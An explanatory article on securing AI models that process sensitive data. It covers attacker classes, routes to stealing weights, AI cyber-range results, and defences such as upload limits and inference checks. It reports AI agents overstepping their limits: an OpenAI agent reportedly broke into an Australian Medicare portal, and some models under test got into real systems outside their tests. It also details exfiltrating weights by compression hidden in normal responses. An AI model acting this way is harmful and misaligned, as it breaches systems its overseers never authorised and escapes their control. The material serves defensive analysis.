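# Cybersecurity of AI models that process sensitive data: threats, access controls and allied incident response

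## What needs protecting in an AI system that handles sensitive data?

The cybersecurity of AI models involves protecting the models, the data they process and the machines they run on. A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. Organisations now give such models material that they once kept inside their own systems, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists healthcare, scientific research and education among the fields that already use them. Sensitive data and an expensive, reusable model therefore end up on the same machines. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect the growing value of AI systems to attract more theft and sabotage.

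Defenders usually start from a threat model, a statement of what they are protecting, from whom, by which routes of attack and under which assumptions. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) divides possible attackers into five grades, from hobbyists to the best state intelligence services. What attackers might want depends on the system.

In an invented example, an Australian health ministry gives its claims staff an AI assistant. A US company developed the underlying model, and a cloud company runs it in a data centre in the European Union. The ministry's engineers wrote the software around the model, including a tool that searches patient claims in a database in Australia. When a clerk asks why the ministry refused a payment, the assistant finds the claim, reads the clinic's notes and drafts an answer. The notes travel to the EU and back in the process.

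### From training data to a working assistant

The model existed long before the ministry signed a contract. Its development pipeline is everything that turns data into a released model, including data collection, training code, computing clusters, storage, testing and suppliers. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, covers the stages from planning and data collection through building, testing and deployment to daily operation.

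Early in an AI system's development, most of what is worth stealing is know-how. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call the new methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights". Some concern training, such as a better network design or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing that a language model needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. An insight may fill tens of thousands of lines of code, or it may fit into a few sentences that an engineer could let slip in conversation.

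Developers scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial aggregators, so, as RAND points out, they seldom have exclusive control of it. Secrecy matters more when the data includes medical records or a company's internal documents. Even public data needs protection against tampering, because anyone who can change the examples a model learns from can change its decisions.

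Training uses data and methods to produce a model's weights. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and the work of gathering the data and developing the methods.

Test records also need protection, because an attacker could use them to learn which attacks succeeded against the model and which faults the developer has yet to repair. The NSA and its partners want developers to test a model again whenever they feed it new data or user feedback, and to guard that feedback as closely as the original training data. If the developer uses corrections from the ministry's clerks to update the model, those corrections need the same protection.

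The developer stores the weights and copies them wherever people need the model. RAND distinguishes five settings: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public programming interface through which customers send requests, and an installation that a separate organisation runs for itself. If a copy in any of these settings is badly guarded, an attacker can steal the weights from it, however well the other copies are protected.

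Once the assistant is in use, the ministry's assets need protecting as well as the developer's. Clerks send prompts (questions and instructions), often with files attached. The search tool adds claims from the database, and the model's answers may repeat or summarise them. Even a two-line summary of a psychiatric claim is about as sensitive as the claim itself. The NSA and its partners recommend that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input.

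Logs and credentials also need protection, though they are easy to overlook. Logs record who asked for what and how the system responded. Investigators need them after a breach, but a log that holds complete prompts also holds a second copy of the patient data. A credential is a digital key that lets the assistant into the claims database. The assistant needs one because it is an agent, a model that can act through other software. An attacker who obtains the key, or steers the agent that holds it, can reach the claims without stealing the model. The principle of least privilege therefore says that each person, program or agent should have only the access its task requires. A key for the ministry's assistant might allow it to read one claim at a time, but not to export the database or alter a payment.

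### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify failures by whether an asset loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means only authorised people and programs can read the asset. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, and availability means it works when its users need it.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached confidentiality by breaking into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and reaching non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The AI system was the intruder in this case, but an assistant that showed one patient's claims to another would also breach confidentiality.

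Integrity failures can be much harder to notice. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. For example, someone could plant false billing examples in the training data for a claims model, so that it learns to treat one pattern of fraud as normal. Because the attacker has taken nothing and the service runs as before, the attack may not set off any alarm. The NSA and its partners warn that bad data harms the models that learn from it and any later models that developers build on top of those.

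The most likely attack on availability is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If it locks the machines that run the assistant, the clerks can no longer use the assistant. The WannaCry attack, which predates today's AI assistants, gives an idea of how far ransomware could spread. RAND cites figures of 200,000 infected computers in 150 countries, with a reported 40 per cent of healthcare organisations affected.

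These properties conflict. A model on a disconnected computer in a locked room is hard to steal, but a clerk in another city can't use it. RAND notes that commercial customers expect constant online access, which limits how far a developer can isolate its weights. At the strictest of RAND's five levels of defence, the developer would leave the service down rather than break a rule that protects the weights. A health ministry with payments to make might well break the rule to restore the service.

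That difference limits what the ministry can learn from the best-known frameworks. RAND's weight study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, concentrate on loss of confidentiality. A high rating on either scale would be evidence that the ministry's supplier has a model that is hard to steal, but much weaker evidence of protection against poisoned data, outages or the exposure of patient claims.

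### Why weights are unlike an ordinary database

Stealing the developer's weights is a different task from stealing the ministry's claims database, though both are files on servers. The database consists of separate records, so a thief can use one patient's claims without the rest. The weights form a single large file, which runs to terabytes for leading models. RAND doubts that one per cent of the file would be of much use, though it thinks a quarter might be enough to reproduce dangerous abilities in some designs.

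Exfiltration is the movement of data or weights out of a protected system without permission. Model weights are large, and exfiltration is easier to notice when it involves terabytes. Most people who work with a model also need only its answers, which the developer can provide through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. Algorithmic insights offer neither advantage, since they are often small and many employees must know them to do their jobs.

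A model's weights are most exposed while the model is running. Encryption protects them in storage and in transit, but processors need them unencrypted to compute an answer. A database server also decrypts what it reads, but a single query may touch only a few rows. A model uses weights from every layer for each word it produces, so the host keeps all of them loaded for as long as the service runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists several parties that could then read the weights and prompts on an ordinary server, including the host's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, another customer on the same machine, and a person with physical access.

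Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The hardware keeps data and weights encrypted in memory with keys that the machine's operator never holds. It also issues a signed measurement of the software it has loaded, so a remote customer can check what is running before sending anything, a process called attestation.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted inside the graphics processor. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, say they do. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the data in the processor's memory is unencrypted and protected by access controls. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security guarantee held, so their results cannot settle the question.

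The last difference is that the ministry can cancel the assistant's credential if someone steals it, but the developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of the weights. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a model among the best of its day, and possibly a second, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Stolen patient records cannot be recalled either, and the harm to the patient may be worse, but the thief can keep using stolen weights to run the model. RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost under half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might infer it from the file. The developer's monitoring and account bans would not apply to the stolen copy.

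Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen insight, such as a training method, can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The insight is worth little to someone who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, unless they can sell it to someone better equipped.

The ministry's claims enter the model with each prompt and are not stored in its weights. Unless the developer later trains on them, a thief who copied the entire model would not obtain any patient's record. Protecting the model and protecting the data it processes are separate jobs, and different organisations have to do them.

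### Who can defend what

The developer has the most power over the model because it chooses the training data, secures the pipeline, trains the model to resist manipulation and can replace a faulty version. However, it cannot decide which patient files the ministry connects to the assistant. Once a copy of the weights is in another company's data centre, the developer also depends on that company's security and staff.

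The cloud host controls the building, the machines and the software that separates one customer from another. Researchers often treat such a host as "honest-but-curious". *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) uses the term for a provider that runs the agreed software correctly but may study whatever passes through it to infer private information. The argument for this assumption is that a cloud company would lose money and reputation if it cheated. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account, or for an insider, meaning a person or AI agent that has legitimate access and uses it beyond what the organisation authorised.

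The ministry has the least technical control, since it cannot inspect the weights or repair the host's machines. But it alone decides which claims the assistant may search, what the assistant's credential permits and how long the ministry's own logs are kept. Restricting the assistant's access limits how much data leaves Australia and could leak from a data centre in Europe.

| Asset | Where it sits | Who controls it | Who else may reach it |
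|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, training code and test records | Developer's systems | Developer | Data suppliers and contractors |
| Algorithmic insights | Developer's code, documents and staff | Developer | Former employees; the host, for any method visible in the software it runs |
| Weights | Developer's storage, with a copy in the EU data centre | Developer owns them; host runs the machines that hold the copy | Host's administrators, unless confidential computing shuts them out |
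| Patient claims database | Australia | Ministry | The assistant, through its credential |
| Prompts, retrieved claims and answers | In transit, and in memory in the EU | Ministry decides what to send | Host during processing; developer if the contract allows it |
| Logs | All three organisations | Each controls its own | Investigators after a breach |
| Credential for the claims search | The assistant's software in the EU | Ministry issues and cancels it | Anyone who steals it or steers the assistant |

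If the ministry ran the model in its own building, there would be no outside host and the claims would stay in Australia, but the developer would have to trust the ministry to protect a complete copy of the model's weights.

A breach of the assistant could concern authorities in Australia, the United States and the EU. The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. In January 2024, CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, named the cyber agencies of all five countries among the partners on a joint guide to using AI securely. The G7 is a forum where Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy, and the EU also takes part. Within the EU, the cybersecurity agency ENISA supports member states, CERT-EU protects the Union's own institutions, and national bodies such as Germany's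 Federal Office for Information Security work with organisations in their own countries.

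## Who attacks AI developers, and how capable are they?

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity, meaning the people, skill, money, time and existing access behind a single operation. The classes run from OC1 to OC5, and each can do everything the classes below it can.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
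| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; better hackers attacking at random |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
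| OC3 (insider) | Usually one person, with fewer resources | Varies | Far less | Legitimate access to sensitive systems | A disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, and access built up over decades | The top few operations of the most capable states |

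The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in more than one class. RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. OC3 and OC4 operations both have about $100,000 per person. The advantage of OC4 operations comes from state resources such as legal cover, the ability to intercept communications, and staff who recruit spies or enter buildings.

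Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A senior researcher with a grudge may have little money and no hacking skill, but already has access that a criminal group would spend months trying to get. RAND puts such insiders and criminal groups together because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the defences only partly overlap.

More recent expert opinion also treats states as the top concern. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and they ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason for caution about parts of the ranking. Those ties matter less here because only governments can carry out such a strategy.

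### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, misusing existing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including distillation (training another model on the target's answers) and flaws in machine-learning software.

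The remaining four categories go well beyond ordinary hacking. One is unauthorised access to data or networks, through wiretaps or by crossing into a network with no outside connection. Another is physical access, which ranges from planting a device to an armed break-in. The last two are supply-chain attacks and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations, though mostly to steal things other than model weights.

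For each route and class of attacker, RAND estimated the chance that one operation would succeed. Each point on its scale from 1 to 5 covers a band of 20 percentage points. Three of the routes show how much the estimates can differ between classes.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
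| Evading physical access controls | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access, and even an amateur has about a 50 percent chance of success. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker has not yet found or fixed. Few people had the skill to find one in 2024, so the estimates rise steeply between OC1 and OC3. Getting past a building's controls requires people on site who are willing to risk arrest, which RAND considered realistic only for states.

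Amateurs score above the minimum on ten of the 38 routes, while the top class gets the maximum score on 20. Nine routes have the minimum score for every class up to OC3 and a higher score for at least one of the state classes, though the number in RAND's text is eight. A developer that is vulnerable to one route may lose its weights, so the number of routes a state can use matters as much as its skill at any one of them.

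RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so these percentages are not the chances of stealing the weights. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, it would succeed about a third of the time. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds. If an attacker ran ten independent operations, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

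The estimates also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only widely available security measures. They apply to the most capable attacker in each class and account for whether that attacker would accept the cost and risk. The figures should be lower on many attack routes for a developer with strong defences.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

RAND interviewed 32 people for the study. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four more had previously done so. Six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. RAND asked for their estimates, showed them draft scores and then held workshops where they could debate the results.

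The published scores are RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, not strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so a given score may depend on a few people. RAND overruled opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a belief that criminals could not carry out an attack they had already carried out.

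The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3. They differed much more over break-ins, spies, suppliers and the abilities of states. They agreed mainly that the uncertainty was large for attack routes specific to AI. The scores are therefore most reliable for the attackers that companies meet often, and least reliable for OC4 and OC5, where a mistake could harm a developer most.

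RAND expects that it is more likely to have underestimated the threat than overestimated it. One reason is that a previously unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can use it again for far less. RAND also assumed that the attacking state was foreign and wanted to stay hidden. A developer would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government if that government were prepared to use its powers at home.

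The scores date from 2024, and RAND marked seven routes where the nature of the attack could change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific routes. It did not mark zero-day discovery, at which AI has since become much better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five classes of attacker in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, so whether the classes are still valid matters for those insights as well as for model weights.

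### Why there are so few known thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted do not necessarily conflict with this finding, since someone who received a model legitimately can also leak it. The finding does not cover 2026, when attackers began to use AI much more.

The lack of known cases is better evidence about criminals than about states. A criminal with stolen weights would probably want to sell them or demand a ransom, and either would likely expose the theft. An intelligence service could secretly run the model in its own data centre for years. The developer might not notice the theft, or might keep quiet about it to protect its reputation.

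If, for illustration, each theft by a state had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public within two years, there would be a 59 per cent chance that five such thefts all stayed secret for that long. The true rate of disclosure is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most long-running intrusions of this kind go undiscovered for years.

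The absence of known thefts does not show that AI developers' defences have worked, because outsiders do not know how often capable attackers have tried. Organisations with large security budgets, including Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, have suffered severe breaches. Most AI developers are much younger, and it would be surprising if they were safer than all of these.

### A model against a hardened network

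RAND measured attackers by the human labour they could command. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing how much of that labour AI models can replace. It puts models in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported on a range called The Last Ones, where taking over a small company's network involves 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

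That network was weakly defended. AISI then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, to build harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building it, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The designers worked from a threat model, and their design went through a security review.

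Most practice networks contain a weakness that their designers planted for attackers to find. The most important difference in Zero Energy is that it had none, so a model could solve it only by finding a path its designers had not intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this as a test of whether models can discover and exploit such a path autonomously.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 per run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

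Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. But every run attacked the same network, so the results are good evidence that the model is consistent and weaker evidence of how well it would do against other companies.

The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further advantages: no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the model extra access. Defenders who noticed the intrusion might have cut it off within minutes. The extra access makes the test a poor measure of whether a model can break in from outside. It matters less for judging what a model can do once inside a network, and real attackers often get inside by deceiving an employee.

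A second evaluation gives a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI developers, includes tests in which the model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" grade. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that the grades do not match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

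### Does a scale based on human labour still work?

A run against Zero Energy costs $168 and takes a few hours, which is well within an OC1 attacker's budget. RAND gave OC1 attackers at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a zero-day, even against a company with ordinary defences. Estimates of an attacker's ability based on team size or budget could now be badly wrong.

RAND's definitions leave some room for operations carried out by AI models. Each class includes operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people with a given budget. If a model does what ten professionals could do in several months, the operation belongs in OC3, whatever it cost. On that reading, the scale still ranks operations correctly, but it has become a much less reliable guide to who can carry them out.

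Even then, a single rank doesn't show how an attacker's ability varies by route. A capable model could help an amateur find software flaws and steal credentials, but not get past a guard or intercept a country's telephone traffic. Twelve of RAND's 38 routes depend on physical access or human intelligence. A model may help an amateur little on those, but on software routes it could make the same person more capable than an OC2 professional working without one. Such attackers don't fit RAND's assumption that a higher class can do everything a lower one can.

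States can use AI too, and they have more computing power and more specialists to direct it. The classes may therefore stay in the same order while each becomes more dangerous. RAND designed its security levels to withstand each class as it was in 2024, so defences that were adequate against OC2 then might not stop an OC2 attacker now. To account for this, a developer can keep RAND's list of routes and re-estimate the software scores for attackers who have a capable model.

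OpenAI avoids the problem by setting its thresholds according to what a model can do. It rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if the model can either find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra before its release, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports a Critical rating for both models. Such a threshold measures how dangerous a model is, but not who is likely to attack or what other resources they could use.

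Ordinary customers cannot use such a model without its safeguards, which limits what an amateur could do with the public version. A thief with a copy of the weights could run the model without them and use it to attack another developer, so a model that is good at hacking is more valuable to steal.

An attack may sometimes have no hostile person behind it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) were testing the security risks of their models, some of the models got into real systems outside the tests. In most cases the models used basic methods, such as reusing exposed credentials. RAND's classes have no obvious place for an attacker that the developer itself is running. Gekker and colleagues list attacks by AI systems on their own hosts as a threat that the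 field still needs to model, and their experts rated this work among the most cost-effective.

### What attackers have done with AI so far

Real attacks have been less inventive than the Zero Energy runs. According to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

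This fits the broader view in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, one of the agent tools, which makes RAND's classes harder to tell apart.

The difference between the test and the field has a few plausible causes. The attackers that the NCSC described were mostly using cheaper models than those AISI tested, and they probably faced safeguards when they used commercial ones. They also had little need for new methods while so many organisations left old weaknesses open. An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. More capable attackers may also be using new methods without being caught, since the NCSC can only describe incidents that someone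 has detected and reported.

The evidence has been changing quickly. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but not yet a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the rise in agent-driven attacks. The Zero Energy result came a week after that, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The November finding concerned attacks that had already happened, while the December warning concerned what attackers could do if they obtained models as capable as the two that AISI tested.

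For now, defenders have an advantage that the AISI test left out. The NCSC found that current agent tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect if someone is watching. It also warned that future tools might do more to avoid detection.

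## How hard is it to copy a model's weights out of a data centre?

An intruder who has taken over a server that runs a model can read the model's weights, but must still get a copy out of the building. The weights must leave either physically, for example on a drive, or through the data centre's internet connection (Karvonen, 2024, *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*). An intruder working from another country usually has only the connection. The company that runs the data centre controls the equipment at the edge of its network, so it can measure how much data leaves even if the intruder falsifies the server's records.

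Other measures are meant to stop the intruder sooner. One is confidential computing, which the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked fourth among AI security priorities. If those measures fail, how hard the theft is depends mostly on how long the copying takes.

### Working out the transfer time

A defender can estimate that time with a short formula:

transfer time = size of the weights ÷ (compression factor × outgoing rate that escapes notice)

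The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it. To avoid notice, the thief usually has to send data far below the connection's full speed, because a sudden increase in outgoing traffic would attract attention.

The figures in this example are illustrative. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An intruder can send 100 gigabytes a day out of one data centre without anyone noticing, but only 1 gigabyte a day out of a better monitored one. The intruder may also be able to compress the file to a seventh of its size.

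| Unnoticed outgoing rate | No compression (1,000 GB) | Sevenfold compression (about 143 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 1.4 days |
| 1 GB a day | 1,000 days | 143 days |

Each extra day a theft takes gives the defender another opportunity to notice it. If the defender had a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, the 1,000-day theft would almost certainly fail, the 143-day theft would succeed about 24 per cent of the time, and the 1.4-day theft about 99 per cent. Compression could therefore make an otherwise hopeless theft plausible, even in the better monitored data centre.

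### How much smaller a thief can make the weights

Companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model still has to work well and quickly. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen file doesn't have to work until someone repairs it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They replaced small groups of weights with references to a shared list of typical patterns, rebuilt an approximate model from the list, and trained it further to recover the lost quality.

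The compression tests used two small open models from the Qwen2 family and measured quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent. The compression factors below are relative to a file that stores the usual 16 bits per weight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression factor | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
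| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at fourteenfold compression. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 per cent of Qwen2's original training data. When Brown and colleagues gave random weights the same training, the resulting model scored no better than guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved most of the original model's knowledge.

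The larger model did much worse, losing five points at fivefold compression and 22 at elevenfold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain some of the loss. These results support minimal trade-offs only for the smaller model, at about fourteenfold compression, although Brown and colleagues describe 16- to 100-fold compression that way.

They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for Llama-3-70B, a model ten times the size of the larger Qwen2. They based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not test how well the compressed model answered questions. Larger models tended to show smaller errors at a given level of compression. If compression also degrades their answers less, the leading models could be easier to compress than the ones in the table.

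How much compression shrinks the file also depends on the starting format. If the developer already stores each weight in one byte rather than two, a thief who compresses the weights to 1.15 bits each shrinks the file by a factor of seven instead of fourteen. The worked example uses the lower factor.

### What compression does to the theft of a large model

Brown and colleagues then estimated the time needed to steal a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They assume an intruder has taken over a server and can read the unencrypted weights. The intruder has no physical access, and the defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the stolen data can leave only inside the service's normal responses to customers, which the intruder collects through accounts on the service.

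The estimate assumes that the thief can use up to 200,000 accounts a day and that stolen data makes up as much as a tenth of what those accounts receive. At both maximums, 32-fold compression cuts the transfer from about 118 days to under four if customers receive text and images, and from about 6,000 days to about 190 if they receive only text. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day, so compression would raise the text-only theft's chance of success from about 0.25 per cent to 83 per cent.

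These estimates probably favour the thief. They assume thirty-twofold compression, which is more than the strongest level in the table, where the smaller model had already lost eight points. They also assume the same daily chance of detection however many accounts the thief uses, and leave out the risk that someone notices the computing needed to compress the weights on the hijacked server. The comparison between text and images is still useful because it does not depend on compression. A service that sends images gives a thief far more traffic to hide the weights in, so a developer can reduce the risk by generating images on machines that do not hold the language model's weights.

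Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. The first, extra training, made the weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. The second repeatedly rearranged the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. An attacker can partly undo this with standard algebra. In their test, Brown and colleagues recovered a useful layer of the model in tens of training steps, but recovering the whole model seemed much harder.

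Brown and colleagues preferred the third defence, a forensic watermark, which is a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. However, a thief repairing a compressed model might train it on a thousand times as many tokens, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. The watermark would not slow the theft, but it could help the developer prove that a model is stolen and find out which data centre it came from.

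### Limiting outgoing traffic

The defender has more control over the outgoing rate. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed limiting how much data a data centre can send out. The data centre could still answer customers, but the weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them. The limit works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes from a data centre that has sent out only 10 gigabytes.

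An upload limit must still leave room for the data that customers need. In the online discussion of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter defending the idea said that normal outgoing traffic might well be similar in size to the weights of a company's best model. Figures from Brown and colleagues support this. They assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 3 terabytes a day in total, compared with 3.6 terabytes of weights. If the limit were just high enough for those users, a thief who took over all the traffic could copy the uncompressed model in little more than a day.

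Defenders can lower the limit by compressing the responses. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to shrink chat responses to about a tenth of their size without losing any of the text. However, the machines that compress and decompress a response must calculate exactly the same probabilities, because small differences can make the response unreadable.

They also tried a more drastic design, in which the powerful model only answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model that writes the response. With ten answers, or ten bits, the weaker model solved 23 to 72 per cent of the easier problems that it had failed and a stronger model had solved. On harder tests, the range was 7 to 38 per cent. Much of the improvement on the easier tests came from the weaker model checking its own work. The design might suit a dangerous model that few people need to use, but customers of an ordinary service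 would notice the drop in quality.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes such limits in use, along with systems that block traffic when an unusual pattern suggests theft. The company expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies they were not yet that low. Anthropic intended its protections for the weights to stop non-state attackers.

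*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, is much stricter. It proposes keeping the weights in a sealed-off part of the network, with hardware that limits the outgoing data rate even if nobody detects the theft. Staff would have to move anything too large for that limit on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and calls for other controls where this isn't true.

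The wider network would have no outside connections. That could suit a developer using a model for its own research, but not the Australian health ministry in the earlier example, whose clerks need answers from a data centre in Europe.

### Checking responses against the model

A public service therefore needs a way to stop thieves from sending weights out in the traffic that the limit allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model produced the responses that customers received.

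A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A second, trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and should pick the same token. An intruder who sends stolen data out in the model's responses has to change some of the tokens, and the trusted server can look for those changes.

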